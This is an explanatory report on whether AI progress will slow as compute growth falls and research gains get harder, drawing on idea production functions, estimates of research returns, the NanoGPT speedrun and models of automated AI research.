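# Whether AI progress slows as easy research gains run out and computing power stops growing fast

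## Compute, research effort and the pace of AI progress

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, get their abilities from training, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system's output fits a large body of data. These systems have improved fast since about 2010 because developers have put far more computing power, or compute, into training and researchers have found ways to get more out of each calculation.

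Compute requires money, chips and electricity, and its growth may slow sharply during the 2030s. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. If both happen, AI progress should slow unless AI systems become good enough at AI research to make up the difference. The dispute depends on a few quantities that people often conflate.

### Two factors that multiply

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030* (2025), a report Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

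Algorithmic efficiency (A) measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. It triples when the same result needs a third of the compute. Despite its name, it counts improvements in training data as well as in algorithms.

Effective compute is the product of the two, A × T. A developer who doubles the calculations and adopts methods three times as efficient gets a model that would have taken six times the compute under the old methods. Hernandez and Brown gave a similar definition early on, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They imagined scaling up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018, and estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown by a factor of 7.5 million in those six years.

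Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast A grows by fitting a curve relating performance to model size, data and date across more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means A nearly tripled each year. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for T, a tripling of A implies that effective compute grew by a factor of roughly 12 to 15 each year.

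That estimate leaves out post-training, the further training that enables a raw model to, for example, reason through a problem step by step. Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to include it in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that A grows by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That range is wide enough to be a reason for wariness about any argument that depends on a precise figure.

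Multiplying A by T also wrongly treats the two as independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by testing the main innovations at small scale, but could account for less than a hundredfold. Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. In one comparison from their work that Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the gain credited to better algorithms therefore comes from using old algorithms with more compute, and a slowdown in T would show up in measured A as well. A × T is a useful approximation, but only an approximation.

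### Training, experiments and inference

Training is only one use of compute. Experimental compute (E) is used for trial runs and tests of research ideas. Inference compute (K) is used to run trained models, whether to answer customers or to write code for the next model.

Experiments take the larger share of research budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock-market filings disclose their totals, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, but also to synthetic data and models the companies never released. These figures are shares of spending, and the final run's share of actual calculations is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often. The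 boundary between final runs and experiments is also a matter of convention. For example, Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI left out of the final run the "derisking runs" that prepare for it.

GPT-5 shows why it is useful to keep the categories separate. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI trained it with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, the company's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Looking at T alone would therefore have given the false impression that OpenAI was cutting back.

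### The idea production function

Economists link research effort to discoveries with a formula called an idea production function. The version that most writers on AI use comes from Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. In words: how fast a technology improves depends on how much effort goes into research, and on how far the technology has already come. In symbols, leaving out a constant that only sets the units:

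dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises. R is research effort, which combines labour (L), human or AI, with experimental compute. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent β describes how fast discoveries get harder. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that an influential earlier growth model corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1. In that model, a research team of constant size keeps A growing at a constant rate forever. If β is above zero, the denominator rises as A rises, and the same team achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year.

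The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the percentage by which a technology eventually improves for each one per cent increase in effort.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
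| T | Training compute |
| E | Experimental compute |
| K | Inference compute, including what runs AI researchers |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency |
| A × T | Effective compute |
| L | Research labour, human or AI |
| R | Research effort: L and E combined |
| β | How fast discoveries get harder as A rises |
| λ | How much extra effort helps at a given moment |
| r = λ/β | Returns to research effort |

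Notation differs between papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses E for effective research labour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses E for experimental compute, as this report does, but uses C instead of T. Erdil and his co-authors use I for research input.

To illustrate the formula, suppose β and λ both equal 1, so r = 1, and effort consists only of researchers. The team starts at 100 people and triples every year until year 3, when hiring stops. Research productivity, in the fourth column, is the proportional improvement per unit of effort, with year 0 set to 1.

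| Year | Researchers | A | Research productivity | Growth of A over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 300 | 3 | 1/3 | 3 times |
| 2 | 900 | 9 | 1/9 | 3 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 27 | 1/27 | 3 times |
| 4 | 2,700 | 57 | 1/57 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 2,700 | 86 | 1/86 | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 2,700 | 116 | 1/116 | 1.3 times |

A alone showed perfectly steady progress during the first three years. But each researcher was achieving a third as much, in percentage terms, as the year before, and progress stayed steady only because more researchers were hired. A smooth historical trend is therefore weak evidence that discoveries are not getting harder, because it doesn't show how much research effort was needed to sustain it.

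The long-run rule follows from the growth equation. For A to grow at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

long-run growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R

If effort triples every year, A also triples when r is 1, but multiplies by only about 1.7 a year when r is one half. If A grows faster than this rule implies, the denominator catches up and growth falls back to the rule's rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months at the recent pace of input growth. The half-life is longer when inputs grow slowly. With λ = 1, the formula gives about eight months if effort triples yearly, but nearly four years if effort grows 20% a year.

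Any figure for r needs a definition of effort. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what a very large number of AI researchers could do with a roughly fixed stock of chips. Their r is lower than an r that counts all inputs together, since extra researchers achieve less when they share the same chips than when they get extra chips too.

Research effort is also hard to measure. The effort behind better chess programs could include only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow count can grow much faster when a field is young, so the choice affects the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The formula gives structure to reasoning about research, but it is not an established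 law.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the case for a slowdown can be stated fairly compactly.

1. The research problems that remain are harder than those already solved, so each further percentage gain in A takes more effort. In the notation, β is above zero.
2. They also take longer. Some steps must follow one another, and a training run can last three months or more however many people are waiting for it.
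3. The growth of compute will slow. A compute slowdown, in this sense, is a fall in the growth rate; the amount still rises.
4. AI research needs compute, and extra labour cannot easily stand in for it. Economists call the ease of such a swap the elasticity of substitution, and this premise requires it to be low.
5. AI systems that do research will not fully compensate for the other four.
6. So AI progress slows.

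The premises support the conclusion only in combination. Harder problems do not slow progress if research effort grows fast enough, as the first three years of the table show. Premise 3 gives a reason why effort might not grow that fast. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that the existing trend in training compute could continue to 2030. But in May 2026 it noted that spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

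Under premise 4, slower growth in compute slows the growth of both final training runs and the experiments that produce better algorithms. Both effects reduce the growth rate of effective compute, which is the growth rate of T plus r times that of R, where R includes E. If premise 4 is false, labour could keep research advancing while compute lagged, and only the effect on training runs would remain.

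The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the one people dispute. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, list four frictions that could hold back automated research: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. These overlap heavily with the premises above. But Chan and colleagues think the preliminary evidence, though mixed, suggests that automation could overcome all four. The two camps therefore largely agree on what the obstacles are but disagree about how big they are.

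### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI progress will "hit a wall" can mean quite different things.

None of the premises implies that capabilities will stop improving. In the made-up case, A keeps rising by about 30 units a year after hiring ends. Physical limits must eventually constrain progress, but that is a separate argument, and nobody knows how far off those limits are.

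The argument concludes only that progress will slow. If effective compute grows 13 times a year now and its exponential growth rate halves, it will still grow about 3.6 times a year. That is a large change for forecasts, but 3.6 times a year would still be fast growth in most industries.

A slower rate of progress also delays milestones. Whitfill and colleagues put OpenAI's compute projections into a model where research depends on experimental compute and not on labour. In the model, AI systems that complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. The model assumes that extra research labour, including labour from AI systems, cannot offset the slowdown, so it illustrates the slowdown argument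 but cannot test premise 5. A four-year delay is also no evidence about whether the capability is attainable.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Once AI does all the research, better AI amounts to more research effort, so R grows along with A. With compute fixed and no other bottleneck, progress then fades if r for labour is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Even without self-sustaining acceleration, progress could continue at its present speed as long as the numbers of people and chips keep growing.

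### The pace in 2026

AI is currently progressing fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI's September 2026 data insight reports that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Their estimates imply that the index rises about 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute. If gains in A count the same as gains in T, the rise in the best score is equivalent to effective compute growing eight- or ninefold a year. This is a little below the 12- to 15-fold growth implied by the older input trends, but the difference is well within the error bars.

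The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems, measures it mainly on software tasks. Chan and colleagues summarise METR's results as a time horizon that doubled roughly every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. However, the test can no longer measure the newest models well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the time horizon of the most capable models is still doubling every three months.

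Fast AI progress does not mean that training compute has kept growing at its earlier rate. In February 2026 Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. Developers publish little about the training compute of recent models, so outsiders cannot confidently divide the recent gains between A and T.

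## Whether discoveries get harder to make

The best-known evidence that discoveries get harder comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated research productivity for several technologies by dividing each one's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it.

Computer chips are their most striking case. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a regularity called Moore's law, which works out at about 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers behind it rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity fell by about 7% a year. (Bloom and his co-authors derived the "effective number" from research spending, so it covers equipment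 as well as people.)

Other fields look similar. Yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research devoted to them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity now grows more slowly than it did then. Chan and colleagues also list drug development among the fields where steady progress has taken far more labour. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2025) sets out most of these figures and accepts them, but disputes what they mean.

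### How much harder

Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but not how much the difficulty slows progress. To estimate that, we need r, the returns to research effort. By the long-run rule, r is roughly the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort here includes equipment, so this r counts all inputs.

| Technology | Growth per year | Growth of research effort per year | Implied r |
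|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.7% | about 5 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 4.5% to 7.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Research productivity fell by a broadly similar factor for computer chips and crops, because growth stayed steady in both while the number of researchers multiplied. But 1% more research effort eventually led to about 5% more transistors per chip and only 0.2% to 0.3% more grain. Anyone who cites Bloom and his co-authors to predict a slowdown in AI therefore needs to say whether AI research is more like chip research or crop research.

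### Why research would get harder

One explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder, just as the apples left on a tree are the hardest to reach.

Another explanation is the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, specialising or working in bigger teams, but in each case a discovery takes more work. The evidence is fairly good. Academics publish their first solo papers later in life than they used to, and inventors less often hold patents in several fields. The average team behind a patent or paper has grown, and papers cite more earlier work.

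Harrison (2024) did some of these counts for AI in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*. The counts cover 5,186 technical papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-standing journals and conferences, and 1,422 prominent preprints from the last decade or so. Co-authors and references per paper both rose over time, and faster among the preprints.

These counts are weak evidence on their own. A commenter on Harrison's post objected that students now face pressure to publish more papers, and collaborating is one way to do that. He also suspected that the number of AI papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. Harrison conceded that he had stated his conclusion too strongly. He still thought the counts were some evidence, because teams of inventors have grown too, and academic customs can't explain that.

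These explanations have different implications for automated research. If the easy discoveries are gone, they are gone for AI systems as well as people. But the burden of knowledge falls mainly on humans, who need years to read what a language model has already seen in training. Harrison notes that if this burden explains much of the decline, models in which an AI researcher is equivalent to a human one may understate what AI could do.

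### Harder to find, or harder to sell?

The essay in Asterisk argues that researchers are as inventive as ever but markets have become worse at rewarding them. Bloom and his co-authors infer the supply of ideas from productivity. But if plant breeders kept producing better seeds and farmers didn't buy them, perhaps because they hadn't heard of the new seeds or because switching is risky, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

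Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for this in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked US census data on firms to patents and measured ideas by patents rather than growth. They estimated that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977, but the data are too noisy to establish that it increased. To check whether newer patents were just more trivial, they also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms came to produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. Meanwhile, a firm's share price rose less when it won a patent than it used to.

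Ryan Decker and colleagues found that the average firm's productivity had kept growing at its old rate, but less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones. That shift would slow economic growth even if every laboratory worked as well as before.

This is a serious challenge to the economy-wide result, where a new technology needs buyers before it raises productivity. I expect it to be a weaker challenge to the result for chips.

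Transistor density is a property of the chip itself, so sluggish markets can't easily explain why doubling it came to require 18 times as many researchers.

Patents are also a questionable measure of ideas. Firms may file more of them for legal or strategic reasons, and a count of patents does not show how much each invention improves a technology. The share-price result is ambiguous, since a patent could be worth less because it is harder to sell or because it achieves less. Counting breakthroughs helps only partly, because later inventors may echo a patent's wording even if it did not bring a large percentage gain.

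The dispute matters less for AI because algorithmic efficiency does not depend on sales. A developer who finds a better training method can start using it without persuading any customers.

### Percentages or absolute gains

Another objection is that, even if the data are right, there is no reason to expect a fixed number of researchers to produce a fixed percentage improvement every year. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number added each year rose by about as much. The number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity, measured as transistors added per chip per researcher, therefore rose more than 150,000-fold.

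The objection does not hold for crops. Yields rose about 1.8-fold in those forty years, while research effort rose at least 6-fold, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell by more than two thirds. The objection therefore works for technologies that improve very fast but not for those that improve slowly.

Bloom and his co-authors used percentages because they were testing growth models in which a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. Percentages also suit AI because capabilities improve at a steady pace when A grows by a constant percentage. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold gain in effective compute is worth about 15 points, tripling A adds about 7 points whether A goes from 1 to 3 or from 100 to 300. If A grew by the same absolute amount each year, the index would rise more and more slowly.

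### How fast algorithms have improved

Estimates of how fast A grows vary a lot, partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that A triples each year in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but this is best treated as a historical estimate because it covers models only up to 2023. For the whole training process, including post-training, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while Ho's 2026 estimate is about 10. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or a factor of 6.3 a year. At the low end, Gundlach and colleagues find a factor of 1.5 a year for small pre-training runs and 2.5 for the largest.

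Calculating r from these rates also requires the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The last column below applies the tripling assumption to every estimate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Implied r, all inputs |
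|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, small runs | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, largest runs | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Chan and colleagues | Training efficiency | 6.3 times | 1.7 |
| Ho (2026) | Whole process | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | 2.1 (0.6 to 3.6) |

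Cunningham and colleagues use the figure of 3 and get an r of 1. But r ranges from 0.4 to 2.1 depending only on which rate is used. The effort figure is also uncertain, because it comes mostly from 2022 onwards, whereas the tripling of A describes a longer period. If effort grew more slowly in the 2010s, r was higher than 1. Effort may have grown faster more recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

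Despite the spread, the rates all support the claim that discoveries in AI get harder. If effort keeps tripling while A grows at a steady percentage rate, β must be above zero, unless extra effort makes no difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software, including the survey by Erdil and colleagues, also point to diminishing returns. These figures place AI somewhere between crop research and chip research in how much harder discoveries get.

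Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) reach a similar conclusion using data on research spending. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and they use an economic model to infer that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Spending is an imperfect measure of research effort, though, because some of its growth may reflect higher pay rather than more research. Cunningham and colleagues also note that no standard price index suits AI research, where compute gets rapidly cheaper and wages do not.

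### Estimates of r for research labour

A ratio of two growth rates gives r but not its parts, λ and β. To estimate those separately, researchers need a history of both effort and progress, with enough variation in each to see whether progress sped up when effort did. Erdil and colleagues reviewed ways of fitting the idea production function to such histories. But effort and progress usually both rise smoothly, so many combinations of λ and β fit about equally well.

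Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this approach to three subfields of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They counted labour alone. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with these 90% intervals:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration once AI does all the research.

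Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the different authors who had published in each subfield. This counts a student with one paper the same as a leading researcher, and it misses people in companies who don't publish. The count also depends on how broadly the subfield is defined. Suppose A triples every year. Then r is 1 if the number of authors in a narrowly defined field also triples, but 1.6 if the definition includes neighbouring fields that also contributed and the total only doubles. The choice of definition affects r unless the neighbouring fields grew at the same rate.

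Rising compute causes a more systematic problem. Researchers had more and more compute over the years these data cover, so a method that counts only labour wrongly attributes compute's contribution to labour. Suppose, for example, that labour and experimental compute contribute equally to research, and that each year labour doubles, compute quadruples and A triples. Dividing the growth of A by the growth of labour gives an r of about 1.6. But if compute had stayed fixed, each 1% of extra labour would have raised A by only about 0.5% in the long run, so the estimate is three times too high. Gains that appear only in large training runs would also bias the estimate upward.

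Ho and Whitfill's results show some sign of this. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work and waiting should hold λ below 1, so a value this high suggests that something else, most likely compute, was growing along with the number of authors.

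Some errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out post-training and the tools built around a model, so they miss part of what researchers achieved. They also usually measure training efficiency, and nobody knows whether r is similar for inference efficiency. Inference will matter if AI systems take over research, because more efficient inference lets more AI researchers run on the same chips.

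The compute problem looks larger than the others because it affects the whole period and Ho and Whitfill's λ shows signs of it. The r for labour alone could well be below 1, even if the published central estimates are all above 1. But the estimates are too imprecise to settle whether it is.

### Low-hanging apples

So far we have treated A as a single number, and so assumed that researchers at a given level of efficiency are in the same position however they got there. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) drops that assumption and compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent, meaning a model that works on a task by itself, picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people pick slowly but can reach every apple.

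The share of apples still on the tree is then:

remaining = h × e^(−uH − vM) + (1 − h) × e^(−uH)

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach. H is the money spent on human research and M the money spent on agents, while u and v are the rates at which humans and agents, respectively, find unpicked apples per unit of money. (These letters differ from the paper's, which overlap with symbols already used here.) The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and agents search for. The second covers the high ones, which agents can't reach, so it does not include M.

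Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and search five times as fast as people for the same money, with u = 0.1 and v = 0.5.

| Budget | Picked by agents alone | Picked by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 37% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

The agents achieve more than the humans at small budgets, but the humans overtake them at a budget between 4 and 5 units, and beyond that more spending on agents achieves almost nothing. However large the budget, the best plan is to spend the first 2 units on agents and the rest on people. Running the agent twice does not double the gain, because the second run searches branches that the first has already exhausted.

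In this model, a new agent causes a one-off jump in progress. Human research then continues at the same proportional rate until a more capable agent can make harder discoveries. Progress might still look smooth from outside, since companies release models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

In Cunningham and Shetty's model, human effort can follow the usual idea production function, with constant returns in percentage terms, while the returns to agent effort decline as that effort increases. If they are right, an estimate of r based on human researchers would overstate what many identical agents could do.

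Their evidence comes mainly from examples. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, let an agent work for about two days on the code that trains a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Cunningham and Shetty say in one place that an agent's contribution to such a problem, as of March 2026, was worth about a week of professional work, and in another that it was worth about a month, so the estimate is rough.

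The weakest assumption is that the tree holds a fixed set of apples, since in practice one discovery often makes others possible. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model omits how human discoveries give agents more to discover. It also omits the compute that experiments need.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, offers a way to check some of this. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, always on the same chips, so progress comes from better methods and code. By April 2026 they had set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2.

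METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where each idea came from and how deep it was, with help from an AI coding tool. Most of the early records applied techniques that already existed elsewhere. Only one of the first 20 rested on an idea invented in the contest, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's numbers during training, which developers of much larger models later adopted. Contributors still had new ideas after they used up the existing techniques that were easy to apply. A third of the later records rested on ideas invented in the contest, and some of the deepest ideas came near the end.

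The imported techniques had been much cheaper. In a follow-up study in July, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% gain in speed cost around $200 in human labour before about the 19th record and around $2,500 (16 hours at $150 an hour) afterwards. Some of this twelvefold rise is an artefact, because the $200 excludes the work of inventing the imported techniques. The estimate for later records also excludes outside research that contributors drew on, though METR thinks most of those records were original.

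After that jump, the labour needed for a 1% gain stopped rising. METR found that it was about the same when training lasted 3 minutes as when it lasted 1.5, which implies a β close to zero over that doubling of speed. The result surprised METR, which doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

The finding is the best direct evidence against the claim that discoveries get harder, but it is fragile. If β were 1, roughly Ho and Whitfill's average, the effort needed for a 1% gain should have doubled. METR might have missed a doubling. It interviewed two contributors, who gave hours for only six records, and had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates matched the contributors' figures poorly, putting one record that had taken 40 hours at about 7. The contributors also said that the remaining ideas had become harder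 to find, but that their better tools and intuitions had offset this. The effort per gain could therefore have stayed stable even as discoveries got harder, and it would remain stable only as long as people kept getting better at the task.

METR then ran six AI models on the same problem, starting from the 78th record. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR measured the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

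GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up on re-testing. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, with expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's would be worth adopting, and called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". For comparison, METR estimates the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000.

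The horizons depend heavily on how much it costs people to make an improvement. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if a 1% gain cost people $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of these experiments. It does not expect a less wasteful set-up to raise the final speedup much.

These results broadly fit the apple-picking model. The agents made quick gains and then slowed. By July other contributors had reached faster times than any agent's final score, so there were still improvements the agents hadn't found. The results for the newer AI models fit less well, because each doubling of spending kept bringing a roughly similar gain into the thousands of dollars, whereas the apple-picking model predicts that gains level off. The return on each extra dollar still fell steeply.

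The 78th record also included some earlier AI contributions, so some of the easy improvements may already have been made before the agents started. Newer agents may also get further. As The Decoder pointed out, METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since. The study is better evidence that a given generation of agents runs into diminishing returns than that later generations will stop at the same point.

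### Whether new methods refill the stock

Individual techniques eventually stop yielding gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can only get twice as fast. Filtering bad text out of the training data also seems to give a one-time boost. A can therefore keep multiplying only if researchers keep finding new kinds of improvement.

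Reasoning training is the most important recent example. Developers have a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as problems in mathematics or coding, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This raised questions that barely mattered before, such as how to design good practice problems and how to grade them. Cunningham and colleagues think that developers are only beginning to learn how to build these training environments, and that AI systems could help. This new area of research therefore seems to have many easy gains left.

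The speedrun can't show this effect, because its rules fix the task. A contributor who discovered a better way to teach reasoning would gain nothing on the leaderboard. Estimates of A for pre-training can't show it either. The older estimate was 3 times a year, while Ho's estimate for the whole process is 10 times. We would expect such a gap if post-training had added a large new stock of improvements. But Ho's 80% interval starts at 2, so the gap could also be measurement error.

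The historical estimates of r already reflect some new methods that made more easy gains available, since the transformer arrived in the middle of the period they cover. Another such method is therefore not necessarily a reason to expect faster progress than r implies. A forecaster who assumes that r will stay the same is assuming that researchers will keep finding methods as important as the transformer or reasoning training, and that the effort needed to find them will rise no faster than before. If such methods become rarer, r will fall, possibly after several years of working through the improvements that the last one made possible.

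It is hard to tell from two or three examples whether discoveries are becoming rarer or more expensive. It would help to know how much research effort went into reasoning training before it worked, and how fast the gains have come since. AI companies have not published research spending over time in enough detail to show either.

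## Why the problems that remain may take longer to solve

So far, this report has called a problem harder if it takes more work. A problem can also take more time, and adding workers doesn't always shorten that time. Suppose a project needs 1,000 person-months of work that people can divide freely. A team of 1,000 finishes in a month. But if the project includes eight three-month experiments, and researchers need the result of each one to design the next, it takes at least two years however many people join.

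The idea production function has no such minimum. It gives the growth rate of A as R^λ / A^β, so a large enough R produces any growth rate, even if λ is small. If λ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 times the effort makes progress 100 times as fast. The lack of a minimum hardly mattered while research staffs grew two- or threefold a year, but it would matter a lot after full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

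### Steps that must wait for one another

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, argues that money speeds up research most when there are several approaches to try in parallel and tests give results quickly. Money helps less when scientists must solve sub-problems in a fixed order, or when a test requires lengthy training in the physical world.

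In AI, the most important delay of this kind seems to be the training run, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this delay, though nobody knows how much either can help. Developers can keep improving an existing model through post-training instead of starting again, and they can use more efficient methods to shorten the training needed for a given capability.

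A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law shows how much the slow steps matter. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Doing 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast. Doing that 40% instantly would raise the figure to just 1.67.

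Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research as people organise it now. Suppose a developer spends three months preparing each model and three months training it. AI researchers who did all the preparation instantly would only double the pace, because training would still take three months. But people will have a strong reason to reorganise the work. If the developer instead released an improved version of an existing model every two weeks, improvements would no longer have to wait for a three-month training run.

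### How many researchers can work at once

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the usual growth models overlook this problem. They allow for diminishing returns but assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) summarises his paper on the subject, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

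He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, but someone would have to build the simulator first.

Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, the effective research input is either the researchers and equipment or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents share a project, are one example of this technology.

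AI research can't all be done in parallel, because some calculations in an experiment need the results of earlier ones. A developer with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only if the chips get faster or the methods improve. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. So only a limited amount of research effort is useful at any one time.

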